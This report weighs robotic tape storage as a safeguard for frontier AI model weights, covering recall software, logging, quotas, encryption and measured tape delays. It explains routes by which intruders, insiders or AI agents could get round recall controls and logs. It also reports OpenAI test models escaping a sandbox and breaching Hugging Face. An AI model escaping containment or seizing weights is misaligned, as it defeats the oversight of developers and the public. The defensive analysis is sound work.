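# Storing frontier AI model weights on robotic tape: does slow, logged retrieval prevent theft?

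## Model weights, storage tiers and the proposed safeguard

Storing model weights on robotic tape is a proposed safeguard against the theft of advanced AI systems. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. Under the proposal, the developer of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day) would move its copies of the weights from disks to tape cartridges in a robotic library. Retrieving them would require a request to an automated system, which would log the request, fetch the cartridge and copy the data out, so a thief would have to wait and would leave a record.

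The value of this safeguard depends on which copies go to tape, who is trying to steal them, and whether tape adds any protection beyond what the same approvals and logging would provide on an ordinary disk.

### Why one copy is enough

Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry task force on protecting AI data centres, described weights in the talk *Security* as massive matrices that are mostly kept in data centres, though some are still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Weights are stored as large files, and copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the copying.

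The case for guarding model weights in particular comes largely from RAND (2024), an American research institute, and rests on how much less it costs to run a stolen model than to train one. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense but still needs computing power and the model's architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit. RAND estimated the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) and thought a thief might infer the architecture from the weights. These prices are from 2024, but the argument depends only on the enormous gap between them.

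Thiergart pointed out that whoever holds the weights can also remove the safety training added before release, and that the developer loses any say over who uses the model and for what. The developer cannot take back a leaked model, and RAND counted at least one case by 2024, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked.

The owner has to protect every copy because a thief needs only one. A developer that moves one copy to tape and leaves nine on disk gains very little, and RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes going after additional, less secure copies. Live copies are in use for training, research or serving users, while dormant ones, such as retired models, old checkpoints (snapshots from partway through training) and recovery copies, are not. RAND noted that commercial models normally have to be available online at all times, so their only copy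 can't be on tape. The proposal can therefore cover dormant weights, but it leaves live copies as exposed as before.

The size of model weights makes them somewhat harder to steal. RAND assumed that frontier models take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to spot or block. An outbound limit uses this by capping how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. However, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression makes it easier for attackers to sneak weights out of a data centre, so a thief has to move less data than is stored on tape.

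### Theft and unauthorised use

Theft means taking a copy of the weights away, whereas unauthorised use means running the model without permission, possibly on the owner's own machines and without the weights moving. Anthropic had a case of unauthorised use with Mythos, a model it had offered to a select group of companies for testing. According to Bloomberg's reporting, relayed in techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*, a group made an educated guess at the model's online location. The group drew on information from a breach at Mercor, which makes AI training data, and on one member's access through contract work. No storage arrangement would have stopped them, because they used a model that was already running.

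Tape does affect unauthorised use of dormant models. An employee who wants to run a retired model in-house, perhaps one with weaker safety training, would first have to request it from the tape library, and the request would be logged, just as it would be for a thief.

The proposal does not cover distillation, which means training a different model on the outputs of a live one, without access to its weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and FBI have said China-based AI companies are distilling American frontier models.

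### Four adversaries

RAND ranks attackers in five categories, each with all the abilities of the ones before it, and bases its five security levels on these categories. For a storage design, it is more useful to group attackers by what they can reach physically and electronically, which gives four cases different enough to treat separately.

An outside intruder has broken in over the network, through a software flaw or a stolen password, and has nobody in the building, so they can act only by sending commands to machines.

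An employee with access already has valid credentials and may be able to walk up to the tape library. The employee also knows which requests look normal and whether anyone reads the logs. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about a good deal but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

A state intelligence service can hack the network and also bribe or blackmail a member of staff, or get its own candidate hired. It can also be patient. RAND observed that most of the advanced, persistent intruders in this class go undiscovered for years, and a retrieval that takes an afternoon does little by itself to stop someone who has already spent a year inside a network. AI companies are hiring from US intelligence to counter this kind of espionage (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). But Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described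 both sophisticated insiders and state attackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

The last adversary is an AI agent with system privileges, meaning a program built on an AI model that carries out tasks by itself and is authorised to issue commands on the company's systems. Thiergart argued that companies should treat such systems as a new type of insider threat. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI said in July 2026 that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, a sealed test environment, and compromised parts of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. The agent system carried out tens of thousands of automated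 actions over a weekend, and DW quoted Hugging Face as saying that an autonomous agent system had driven the intrusion "end to end". The incident is an imperfect match for the insider threat because that agent attacked Hugging Face from outside. An agent that a company has trusted with storage commands would start much closer to the weights and might not need to break in.

### Online, nearline and offline

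Storage engineers sort data into tiers by how readily a computer can access it, but they define the tiers differently. The dictionary published by SNIA (2026), a storage industry association, defines them by access time. "Near-online" data is accessible after a moderate wait, usually measured in seconds, while "offline" data may be inaccessible for an extended period, as with removable media at a remote site. Another common usage defines the tiers by who loads the medium.

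A robotic tape library fits awkwardly into the time-based scheme. *Best practices for managing files within tiered storage file systems with tape* (Haustein, 2020) gives the usual wait for a file on tape as one or more minutes, which is slower than SNIA's near-online but much faster than a trip to a remote site. The who-loads rule is better for questions about theft because it classifies storage by whether a command alone is enough to get the data. Under that rule, online data is readable at once, nearline data after a machine loads the medium, and offline data only after a person connects or loads it.

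This makes the proposal ambiguous, because putting weights on tape often doesn't take them offline. A cartridge in a library slot is nearline, since a robot will load it on a network command. If the cartridge is moved to a shelf, it is offline, since a person must fetch it. The move changes how well the weights are protected, even though the data and the medium stay the same.

An intruder with a storage administrator's credentials can use a nearline cartridge like a slow disk, because a robot loads it on command. To read an offline cartridge, the intruder, whether a human or an AI agent, must get a person to load it. A forged work order might achieve this, but that is a different attack and can fail in different ways.

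For the employee, a cartridge on a shelf can be easier to steal than one in the robotic library, because it fits in a pocket and taking it sends no command for the library software to log. *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, lists physical theft of storage media among the threats to storage. Whether the shelf is safer than the robot therefore depends on the locks, cameras and inventory checks around it. A state service would presumably study both and pick the weaker. The proposal specifies automated retrieval, so it describes a nearline system, which lacks any benefit that comes from a person having to load the tape.

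### The design in steps

Existing software, called hierarchical storage management, moves files between fast and slow storage by policy and brings them back on request. The storage industry abbreviates this to "HSM", the only meaning SNIA gives for those letters. In writing about the security of weights, however, "HSM" nearly always means hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds cryptographic keys and uses them without revealing them. Advice to protect weights with an HSM therefore usually refers to this device, not to tape storage.

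Applied to weights, the design runs as follows.

1. The developer writes the weights to the slow tier. Moving a file from fast storage to a slower tier is migration.
2. The software deletes the disk copies and leaves a stub, a small placeholder that records where the file now lies. This step neither delays nor records anything by itself. It removes the easy target, so that anyone who wants the weights has to go through the steps that follow.
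3. Someone who needs the model submits a request, and the system logs who asked, for what and when. The log is there to record, and it also deters anyone who expects a colleague to read it.
4. Two authorised people approve the request before anything runs, a rule known as two-person approval. It deters the lone employee, who now needs an accomplice or a convincing lie, and it can stop a request outright.
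5. The robot loads the cartridge into a drive. This is delay.
6. The drive copies the file back to disk, which is more delay, and the amount grows with the size of the file. The copying back is a recall, and the recall time runs from the request to the last byte arriving on disk.
7. The requester uses the staged copy, the readable copy that the recall has left on disk. Nothing in the design protects the weights at this point. They are online again.
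8. The software deletes the staged copy, which shortens the period of exposure. It cannot reach any further copy that somebody made in the meantime.

Most of this is routine for storage engineers. Haustein describes a version that uses Glacier, Amazon's interface for archived data. To read an archived file, a user must first issue a restore command that sets how many days the disk copy will last. The system then recalls the file from tape and sends it back when the time is up. In Haustein's worked example, a single user issues the restore command and downloads the file. A developer that wanted two-person approval would have to add it.

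Software can enforce requests, approvals, logs and timed deletion on any storage medium, including disk. Tape itself mainly adds delay, because the weights must be loaded and copied back to disk. The case for tape therefore depends mainly on whether anyone can use that delay to stop a theft. A log entry read a week later may identify the thief, but it doesn't bring the weights back. The delay helps if the request triggers an immediate alert and someone with the authority to cancel the recall sees it before the copying finishes. This assumes that the attacker cannot silence the alert or approve the request, which is a large assumption when the attacker is an intruder or an AI agent with administrator rights.

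Nobody appears to have published a test in which attackers tried to steal weights from such a system, so the evidence is indirect. Storage documentation explains how recall works, but it was written with cost and convenience in mind. Working archives have measured their retrieval delays, but for authorized users. The size and compressibility of weights can be used to calculate how much data a thief must move, but not whether a guard would notice. Physical security has a developed theory of delay, but it was developed for doors and fences and has to be adapted to data storage. Reported losses of tapes and backups mostly involve other kinds of data. Security standards reflect judgments about what is prudent, which are weaker evidence than a trial.

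## How tiered storage moves files out and brings them back

Hierarchical storage management exists to save money, since tape costs less than disk and people stop reading most files after a while. The proposal would use the same systems to keep people out, a purpose their designers mostly didn't have in mind.

IBM's version is among the better documented, and *Deploying a Solution that Combines IBM Spectrum Protect for Space Management* (Haustein and Müller-Wicke, 2020) describes it command by command. It connects Spectrum Scale, a file system shared by a cluster of servers, to Spectrum Protect, a separate storage server that manages the tapes. Suppose a developer uses it to store a retired model saved as one large file.

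### From disk to tape

The file starts out on disk only. An administrator writes rules that choose files for migration by attributes such as age, size and folder. For example, a rule can pick every file that nobody has opened for more than 30 days. Another can start migration when the disk is 90% full and stop it at 70%. These rules manage disk space. Under the 30-day rule, a model that somebody opens every few weeks never leaves the disk. A developer protecting weights would select them by folder and migrate them at once.

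The software can also premigrate the file, which means copying it to the storage server while keeping the disk copy. Migrating the file later takes little time, because the software only has to free the disk space. Haustein and Müller-Wicke consider premigration suitable for archives whose files don't change, which includes retired weights. But premigration doesn't protect the weights from theft, since the disk copy is as easy to steal as before and there is now a second copy.

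Even a fully migrated file may not be on tape yet. The storage server can keep its data on solid-state drives, disks, tape or a cloud service. The two engineers advise against migrating straight to tape and recommend using a disk buffer first, big enough for a day's migration. Until the server moves the weights from that buffer to tape, they are on the storage server's disks.

When migration finishes, only the stub remains on the original disk. It includes the file's name, size and dates, plus an identifier the storage server uses to find the contents. The file looks unchanged in a folder listing, so an intruder can still see which retired models exist and how big they are. An administrator can leave the beginning of each file on disk, up to 1 GB according to IBM's *Stub file size*, and programs can read that part without a recall. The default on this file system is zero, which is the right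 setting for weights.

### Opening a migrated file

With transparent recall, nobody has to ask for the file. Opening it is enough:

1. A program tries to open the file, and the operating system checks whether the user has permission to read it.
2. The file system pauses the program and passes the request to a recall service.
3. The recall service takes the identifier from the stub and asks the storage server for the contents.
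4. If the contents are on tape, the robot loads the cartridge and the drive winds to the right position.
5. The server sends the data back, and the recall service writes it to disk.
6. The file system releases the program, which reads the file as if it had been there all along.

Transparent recall checks the user's permission only in step 1, using the same check that protected the file on disk. The recall service then fetches whatever the stub points to, without requiring a reason or a second login. An intruder who has stolen a researcher's password can therefore read every migrated model that the researcher could read, once the files have been recalled.

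Software starts some of these recalls without anyone intending it. Haustein gives the example of the Finder, the file browser on Apple computers, which opens every file in a folder to draw thumbnails and can set off what he calls a recall storm. This is a nuisance for the storage team and a worse problem for a security team, because a thief's recall will look much like the rest if unintended recalls are frequent.

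The thief may not have to wait for the whole file either. In IBM's default mode, called normal, the program stays paused until the whole file has arrived. In streaming mode, it can read the part that has arrived while the rest follows, and in partial mode, the software fetches only the part of the file that the program requested. A single command changes the mode for a given file. IBM's *Recall modes* describes similar behaviour on Windows, where programs can start reading a large file during its recall. Streaming lets a thief send weights out of the building while the recall is still running. Because the two transfers overlap, a guard has less time to react between the request and the last byte leaving. A developer who wants the full delay has to keep streaming and partial recall switched off.

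### Recall by explicit command

In selective recall, someone tells the software which files to fetch. Storage engineers like this method because the software can sort a long list by cartridge and position, then load each tape only once.

Tiered storage also lets the developer control retrieval, provided that opening a stub no longer recalls the file. IBM offers an option that refuses every recall except a sorted one started by command. According to IBM, a program that opens a migrated file then gets an access error. The option is off by default, and premigrated files stay readable even when it is on. Anyone who can edit the local configuration file that contains the setting can turn transparent recall back on.

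Haustein and Müller-Wicke describe another way to block recalls, for folders shared with Windows computers. Users then have to send the file name to an administrator, who runs the recall. As a side effect, a person has to handle each request for the weights. But one administrator can run a recall alone, even for a file that nobody requested.

*Using IBM Spectrum Discover to facilitate a workflow for tape optimized recalls* (Haustein, 2022) describes the workflow closest to the proposal's automated retrieval. Transparent recall is turned off. A user marks the files they want in a catalogue, and a background process regularly looks for marked files and recalls them, with no second person involved.

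Collecting requests this way adds its own delay. In an earlier article, Haustein mentions a service agreement under which users wait two hours because the software runs recalls in batches. That wait comes from the schedule, so a developer could impose the same wait on files stored on disk.

dCache, a storage system that physics laboratories use for large scientific data sets, can restrict who may bring files back from tape. According to dCache's *Stage Protection*, the rules can depend on the user, the user's group, the set of files and the transfer protocol. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, planned a similar restriction. Under the plan in CERN's *EOS namespace access control lists need to be extended*, only "power users" may retrieve files from tape. A researcher without this permission could read a model while it was on disk but couldn't bring it back from tape.

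dCache's developers added this feature because tape access is expensive and they wanted to prevent "stage mayhem" by careless users. It works against a stolen researcher's account all the same. It does little against a stolen administrator's account, because dCache ships with the rules unset, exempts the root user from every check, and applies changes as soon as somebody saves the file. Mistakes are a risk too. Yurchenko (2022), in *Configuring user access control in CTA*, warned that a misconfigured element in CERN's tape system can grant unauthorised access.

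### What the logs record

Ordinary storage logs are there for troubleshooting, and they fall short of the record of requests that the proposal assumes.

On the IBM system, the administrator chooses whether to specify a log file for migrations and recalls. The sample configuration from Haustein and Müller-Wicke puts this log in a directory for temporary files and keeps the separate error log for five days. The events they list for the server's system log cover the health of the service, such as recall processes starting, stopping or crashing. A developer would also need auditing in the file system or operating system to establish who opened which file. By default, all of these logs are stored on machines that the administrator controls, where the administrator can edit them.

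When IBM's option blocks a recall, a warning appears in the error log once every 24 hours, according to IBM's documentation. An intruder who tried to recall files from a hundred stubs in an afternoon might add only one line to the log.

CERN's system keeps better track of requests. CERN's *Retrieval* says that every request to bring files back gets its own identifier, which the client can use to check progress, cancel, or release the files afterwards. But the disk system forwards only the first request for a file to the tape system. While the staged copy exists, later requests only increase a counter on the disk side. A thief who waits for a colleague's legitimate recall and then reads the staged copy would never appear in the tape system's records. Operators therefore need to log every read of the staged copy as well as the tape requests.

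Somebody also has to see the log in time to act on it. An administrator asked whether IBM's tape archive software could send a notice when it finished recalling a file. Ishimoto (2022), in *notification when Spectrum Archival EE finish migrating/recall for a file*, replied that it had no such mechanism and suggested checking the task list periodically. The developer may therefore have to build the alert that the proposal depends on. Stopping a recall is easier, since both IBM and CERN provide commands to cancel one.

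### Who can command the robot and the drives

The recall service is only one way to reach a tape. A tape library accepts simple commands from the servers attached to it, such as moving a cartridge from a slot to a drive. Someone with root access to one of those servers can send the commands directly and then read the tape in the drive. The library usually also has a management page on the network and a control panel on its front. All of these routes work without a stub and bypass the recall service's permissions, quotas and log. The library may record that a cartridge moved, but it has no information about which files are on it.

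What the thief gets this way depends on the tape's format and encryption. Haustein notes that IBM's Spectrum Archive, another product that adds a tape tier to the same file system, uses a standardised tape format. Other software that supports the format can read the cartridge. A proprietary format would slow a thief down, though probably not a state intelligence service.

Some products divide these powers among roles. Broadcom's table of roles for one backup product shows that general, device and tape administrators can mount and eject tapes, but people with the restore or monitoring role can't. On mainframes, Broadcom's *Authorizations for Commands* describes a right to attach a drive to another user's account, which takes the drive away from the tape manager. A developer would have to guard that right as closely as the right to recall.

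CERN's tape system checks users' and administrators' commands through Kerberos, a network login system, and identifies the disk system by shared secret keys, according to its CERN installation guide. Under CERN's *Security, Identification and Authentication*, a disk system can retrieve only files that belong to its own experiment. This stops one experiment from reading another's data, but it doesn't show that a particular person should have the file. The same document lists five keys created between 2010 and 2014, none with an expiry date. Anyone who copied such a key could presumably pose as the disk system until someone replaced the key.

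An administrator of the IBM system can also start recalls and change the log settings. They can recreate a deleted stub, even for an older version of a file, using the identifier from the storage server's database. These actions all work by typed command, so an intruder or an AI agent with the administrator's rights could take them from anywhere on the network.

### Quotas on recalls

Several products limit how many files a user can recall in a given time. IBM gives the example of five files per 60 seconds in the manual for its Windows client. The software counts the user's recalls over the previous minute and rejects a sixth with a code meaning the file is offline. An administrator can also set the quota to zero.

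Several gaps limit the quota's protection against theft. It applies when a user opens a stub, but not when a user retrieves files through the client's own graphical interface. An administrator can reset the counter. A user who belongs to several groups gets the largest of the group quotas, unless the administrator has set an individual quota for that user.

Commvault's *Setting Up Recall Throttling Using Stub Recovery Parameters* gives an example with 100 files, a limit of 30 recalls per minute and a 15-second wait after each full batch. These settings would allow all 100 files to be recalled within five minutes. The drives may well be slower than that, in which case the settings make no difference.

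Most of these limits seem to exist to protect tape drives and disk space from overload. Enterprise Vault, an archiving product from Symantec, is an exception. Quest's *Copy jobs recalling files from an Enterprise Security Vault return an error* says the product limits recalls intentionally "as a security feature". The limit is a number in the server's Windows registry, and Quest, whose copying software kept reaching it, explains how to raise it.

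All three products limit retrieval by number of files. That makes sense for an archive of millions of documents, because a thief has to open many of them. But a model can be one file or a few hundred, so a limit of five files a minute may not delay its theft at all. For weights, the cap would have to count bytes, add up requests across accounts, and cover every route to the tape.

### Tapes the robot cannot load

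Keeping the cartridge in the library but out of the robot's reach is a firmer barrier. Makers of tape libraries sell this as protection against ransomware, malicious software that encrypts or destroys data and demands payment. It also hinders a thief who wants to read the tape.

The mildest version is a library partition without drives. Quantum's *Rollerblades Grocery Carts and Ransomware* (2020) describes a feature called Active Vault. When the storage software exports a tape, the robot moves it into such a partition, which outside applications cannot reach. IBM's *Defining a logical library with only cartridge slots but without tape drives* (2022) records a customer request for the same kind of partition, which IBM has marked as delivered. The partition stops an intruder who controls only the storage software, but probably not one who controls the library, since the library administrator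 configures the vault, according to the reseller BackupWorks.

An administrator can switch on Quantum's Logical Tape Blocking over the network, but according to BackupWorks, someone has to be at the library's panel to switch it off. Software still enforces this rule, and StorageReview's *Quantum Scalar Ransom Block Creates Physical Barrier to Ransomware* acknowledges that a remote attacker could conceivably get around it.

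Quantum's Ransom Block pushes a magazine of tapes partway out of the library so that the robot can no longer grip the cartridges, though its scanner can still read their barcodes for an inventory check. An administrator can trigger the ejection remotely, but according to TechTarget, a person must push the magazine back in to restore access.

This turns a nearline cartridge into an offline one without anybody carrying it to a shelf. It is the strongest measure in the manuals against a remote intruder or an AI agent, because no command can undo it. An employee in the room can undo it in seconds, and may also find a half-ejected magazine easy to pull out. It also rules out the proposal's automated retrieval, but sending a person to the machine seems a small inconvenience for a retired model that somebody needs twice a year.

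### The copies a recall leaves behind

After an ordinary read, the file is back in the premigrated state, with a staged copy on disk and a valid copy on tape. The staged copy stays until a rule removes it. The 30-day rule takes at least a month to do so, and each new read restarts the count. The rule that waits until the disk is 90% full may never remove it. An hour-long recall can therefore undo the protection for weeks.

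CERN wants its staged copies deleted sooner, mainly so that it can run with a smaller disk buffer. Its system counts the requests for each file and deletes the staged copy once every client has released it. *From stagerrm to evict* (Afonso, 2024) reports that some clients requested the same files thousands of times without releasing them. The automatic clean-up lowered the count by only one per pass, so the copies got stuck on disk. CERN added a command that ignores the count and deletes the copy immediately. A developer storing weights would want deletion to work that way from the start, so that no client can keep a copy on disk by failing to release it.

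Permanently deleting a model is harder than it looks. In an example from Haustein and Müller-Wicke, the storage server still lists two expired versions of a file alongside the current one. Deletion can also put the weights back on disk if the system keeps snapshots, which preserve the file system as it was at an earlier moment. When somebody deletes a migrated file that is part of a snapshot, the software may first recall its contents from tape to keep the snapshot complete. The two engineers advise deleting the snapshots first.

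Storage teams also make duplicates on purpose because tapes fail. IBM's system can require a backup of every file before migrating it, which creates another copy to guard. IBM's guide to Spectrum Archive (2019) describes replicas in separate libraries. Oracle's *Media Management for Migrated Files*, from the manual for a much earlier product, covers automatic cloning of migration tapes.

Drives and cartridges go out of date, so archives periodically copy everything to newer media, which creates more copies of the weights. CERN automates this with a repacking system that, according to its *CTA Operator Tools News* (2024), manages both the transfer and the re-use of old tapes. An old cartridge may still contain the weights until somebody overwrites or destroys it. Nobody can erase data from write-once cartridges, which IBM's software also supports, so the only way to remove a model from one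 is to destroy it. The developer has to keep track of all these copies, including any on tapes it considers empty.

### Encryption and its keys

Modern tape drives can encrypt data as they write it. LTO drives, the most common type, have been able to do this since their fourth generation in 2007. The cartridge then contains only scrambled data, which the drive needs a key to read. The key usually comes either from the storage software, which keeps it in its own database, or from a separate key server.

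Encryption by the tape drive protects well against an employee who steals a cartridge. It does not protect files retrieved through an ordinary recall, because the drive receives the key automatically and decrypts the data as it reads it. The staged copy is readable unless the developer has encrypted the file separately. If the keys are stored in the storage software's database, an administrator who takes over that software controls both the tapes and the keys.

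A developer could instead have a different team run the key server, protect the keys with a hardware security module, and release a model's key only after two people approve. Somebody who bypassed the recall service and commanded the robot directly would then get only encrypted data. Encryption would stop even an attacker with root access to the storage servers from reading the weights, at least until the next approved recall puts a readable copy on disk. This setup would protect an encrypted file on an ordinary disk just as well.

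### Changes that would make recall an access control

Most of the parts exist in one system or another, usually to protect against overload. A developer would have to combine them and remove the storage administrator's control over the settings.

| Change | Ordinary practice | Nearest existing feature | What the developer would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transparent recall | Opening a file recalls it | IBM's option to refuse recalls on opening | A second person's consent to change the setting, and no premigrated copies of weights |
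| Separate approval | Read permission or one administrator is enough | The separate right to recall in dCache | An approver outside the storage team, and a decryption key that stays locked until approval |
| Capped requests | No cap, or a number of files per user | Quotas from IBM and Commvault | A cap in bytes that covers all accounts and all routes to the tape |
| Timed deletion of staged copies | The copy stays until a rule or a client removes it | The expiry date on restored files described by Haustein, and the forced deletion described by Afonso | A short limit that further reads cannot extend, plus removal from snapshots |
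| Logs the storage administrator cannot edit | Optional local files, mainly for troubleshooting | Request identifiers at CERN | Immediate copies to another team's server, covering requests, reads of the staged copy and robot movements, with an alert for each request |

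## Retrieval delays measured in working archives

A recall from tape involves five waits, one after another:

recall time = queue + robot movement + load + winding + file size ÷ (number of drives × drive speed)

The queue is the wait for a free robot and a free drive. The robot then carries the cartridge to the drive, which threads the tape and winds it to the start of the file before copying begins. If two people have to approve the request, the time they take adds to the delay.

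### How long each step takes

*Tape Performance Accelerates* (Moore, 2020) gives typical times for the mechanical steps. The robot takes 4 to 10 seconds, loading takes about 11 seconds, and winding takes 10 to 100 seconds, depending on where the file is on the tape. These figures may understate the delays, because Moore is a storage consultant who was promoting tape and the paper is hosted by Fujifilm, a tape maker. IBM's own tests roughly agree with them.

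Newer drives haven't changed the mechanical delay much. IBM's drive for LTO-10, the latest LTO generation, takes a 30 TB cartridge or a 40 TB one with longer tape. Miyamura (2026) reported in *IBM LTO 10 Tape Drive Full Height Model Performance Position Paper* that a finer directory of tape positions cut the average winding time on the 40 TB cartridge by 8.97 seconds, or 15.25%. That implies an average of about 59 seconds without the directory and 50 seconds with it. These averages are only a guide, because they are for winding between two random points, whereas a newly loaded tape starts from its beginning. The drive also has to wind to the end of the recorded data to fetch the directory, which may take more time than the directory saves when retrieving a single file.

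Recent tape drives copy data no faster than their predecessors. The LTO-10 drive reads up to 400 MB/s, the same as the previous generation, according to an earlier paper on the drive (Miyamura, 2025). IBM's most advanced drive, the TS1170, is no faster. *IBM TS1170 Tape Drive Performance Position Paper* (Miyamura and Matsumiya, 2023) reported that the drive's 50 TB cartridge holds 2.5 times as much as its predecessor's, with no gain in speed. These rates are for data that the drives cannot compress.

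| Step | Time | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | None in an idle library, minutes or hours in a busy one | Other requests, number of drives, scheduling rules |
| Robot movement | 4–10 seconds | The library |
| Load | About 11 seconds | The drive |
| Winding | 10–100 seconds | Where the file lies on the tape |
| Copying | About 42 minutes per terabyte | File size, number of drives reading at once |

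### Two terabytes of weights

Suppose a retired model is stored as a single 2 TB file. One drive at 400 MB/s copies it in 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes. Moving the tape by robot, loading it and winding it to the file add at most two minutes, which is under 3% of the total recall time.

Some archive software spreads a large file across several tapes so that several drives can read it in parallel, and Moore gives three to six drives as typical. Four drives would cut the time to copy the model to about 21 minutes, and six would cut it to 14.

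A cartridge fits into one drive at a time, so drives can only share the work if the developer wrote the model across several cartridges. A model on a single cartridge takes 83 minutes to copy however many drives the library has. If there is a duplicate on a second cartridge, a thief could copy the model faster by reading half from each. A developer who wants the longest delay should therefore keep each model on one cartridge and restrict access to the duplicates, although this also slows legitimate recalls.

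Tape is not especially slow once copying starts. Moore puts an ordinary hard disk at 160 to 220 MB/s, so copying 2 TB from one would take two and a half to three and a half hours, though disk systems are faster in practice because they read from many disks at once. Most of the 83 minutes therefore comes from moving a large file through a single channel of limited speed. A developer could get the same delay from disk by limiting the connection to 400 MB/s, or 3.2 gigabits per second. Tape itself adds only the two minutes the machinery takes and any time spent in a queue.

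### IBM's timed recalls

The best public check on this arithmetic is a small experiment at IBM. Haustein (2022), in *Comparing duration of optimized and normal recalls with IBM Spectrum Protect*, wrote files of random content onto one LTO-8 tape, two generations behind the current format, and timed how long it took to copy them back to disk. The times include loading and positioning the tape, and each is an average of several runs.

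The experiment compared ordered recalls, in which files are sorted by their position on the tape, with ordinary recalls, in which separate requests for all the files compete for the tape.

| Files on the tape | Ordered recall | Ordinary recalls |
|---|---|---|
| 100 files of 4 KB | 101 seconds | 142 seconds |
| 1,024 files of 4 KB | 118 seconds | 769 seconds |
| 1,000 files of 10 MB | 150 seconds | 8,893 seconds |
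| 100 files of 1 GB | 343 seconds | 3,400 seconds |
| 20 files of 10 GB | 691 seconds | 1,630 seconds |

In the first row, the files add up to less than half a megabyte, so nearly all of the 101 seconds must be overhead. In the last row, the drive copied about 200 GB, which takes a little over nine minutes at an LTO-8 drive's rated 360 MB/s. That leaves about two minutes for everything else. The ordered recalls therefore roughly match the formula, with one or two minutes of overhead followed by copying at close to full speed.

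In the ordinary recalls of many small files, the drive spent nearly all its time stopping, winding and starting again. Recalling 1,000 files of 10 MB took almost two and a half hours, or about nine seconds each, although copying one file takes about three hundredths of a second. Sorting the same files cut the wait to two and a half minutes.

This affects weights because developers often split a large model into many files. At the rates in the table, retrieving a 2 TB model stored in 10 GB files would take about four and a half hours by ordinary recall and a little under two hours by ordered recall. With 10 MB files, ordinary recall would take about three weeks. These figures are extrapolated from a much smaller test, but they suggest that a developer could greatly lengthen the delay by splitting the model into smaller files.

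The extra delay would be a fragile defence, though, because an administrator can remove most of it by starting an ordered recall with a single command. A thief with the fewest access rights, such as an intruder using a researcher's stolen password, would wait longest.

Haustein's library was also idle apart from the test, which used one tape, with no queue and nobody else using the drive. Working archives show how competing requests for the robot affect retrieval delays.

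### Measurements from busy archives

*An Analysis of File Migration in a Unix Supercomputing Environment* (Miller and Katz, 1993) is an early detailed study of the storage system at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), an American climate and weather laboratory. It covers about 3.5 million requests that the system handled between October 1990 and September 1992. Miller and Katz measured the time from the request to the first byte, so their figures exclude the time spent copying the file.

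The average wait for a read was 115 seconds for tapes in the robotic library and 293 seconds for shelved tapes, which an operator had to fetch. Even reads from disk waited 32 seconds on average, almost entirely because of queues. The median wait for disk was only 4 seconds, but users queued behind a large file had to wait for it to finish.

Miller and Katz used the disk figures to estimate how long each tape request had queued, then worked out how long the other steps took. The robot took under 10 seconds to fetch and mount a cartridge, and winding the tape took about 50 seconds. An operator took about two minutes to mount a shelved tape. Operators' times varied much more than the robot's, and one in ten requests for shelved tapes was still waiting after 400 seconds, by which time the robot had served nearly all of its requests.

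Winding a tape in 1992 took about as long as it does on an LTO-10 drive now, but copying was much slower. NCAR's drives usually copied at about 2 MB/s, so a 2 TB set of today's weights would have taken more than 11 days to copy. The library could not have held them, though, because its 6,000 cartridges had a total capacity of 1.2 TB.

Frank, Miller and colleagues (2012), in *Evolutionary Trends in a Supercomputing Tertiary Storage Environment*, went back to NCAR nearly twenty years later and found that the wait for the first byte had become longer, even though computers and storage devices were much faster. In the talk *Archival Storage at NCAR*, Miller (2012) said that most delays had improved, but not all. Both could be true if each device had become faster while a larger share of requests had to go to tape. Either way, the longer wait is a reason not to predict an archive's delay from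 the specifications of its drives.

The largest set of measurements comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which uses tape far more heavily than most archives. *Analysis of the ECMWF Storage Landscape* (Grawinkel, Nagel and colleagues, 2015) studied logs of 9.6 million tape loads from 2012 and 2013, about nine a minute. It reports separate figures for the weather database and for the archive where staff and other users keep their own files.

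| Archive and period | Sample | What the researchers timed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCAR, 1990–1992, robotic tape | 480,545 reads | Request to first byte | Mean 115 seconds |
| NCAR, 1990–1992, shelved tape | 436,922 reads | Request to first byte | Mean 293 seconds |
| ECMWF weather database, 2012–2013 | 6.7 million mounts | Mounting the tape | Median 35 seconds, mean 54, slowest 1% above 262 |
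| ECMWF user files, 2012–2013 | 2.8 million mounts | Mounting the tape | Median 32 seconds, mean 48, slowest 1% above 257 |

The typical tape mount at ECMWF took about half a minute, and the slowest 1% took more than four minutes. The robot moves at much the same speed each time, so the long waits presumably come from competition for robots and drives. Delays also add up when a request involves several tapes. Grawinkel and colleagues listed unpredictable, "stacking" delays among the drawbacks of heavy tape use, and the weather database rejects queries that would need too many tapes.

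A retired model stored on one cartridge would need only one mount, so delays wouldn't add up across mounts. It might also spend very little time in a queue. ECMWF's queues exist because thousands of people use the archive, while a library that held only dormant weights might handle a few requests a month. Its delay would then be close to the minimum the machinery allows, as in Haustein's test setup.

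A thief could also choose a quiet time. At NCAR, reading rose sharply at 8 a.m., declined after 4 p.m. and dropped at weekends. At 3 a.m. on a Sunday, there would probably have been few other requests to delay the thief's and few staff to notice it.

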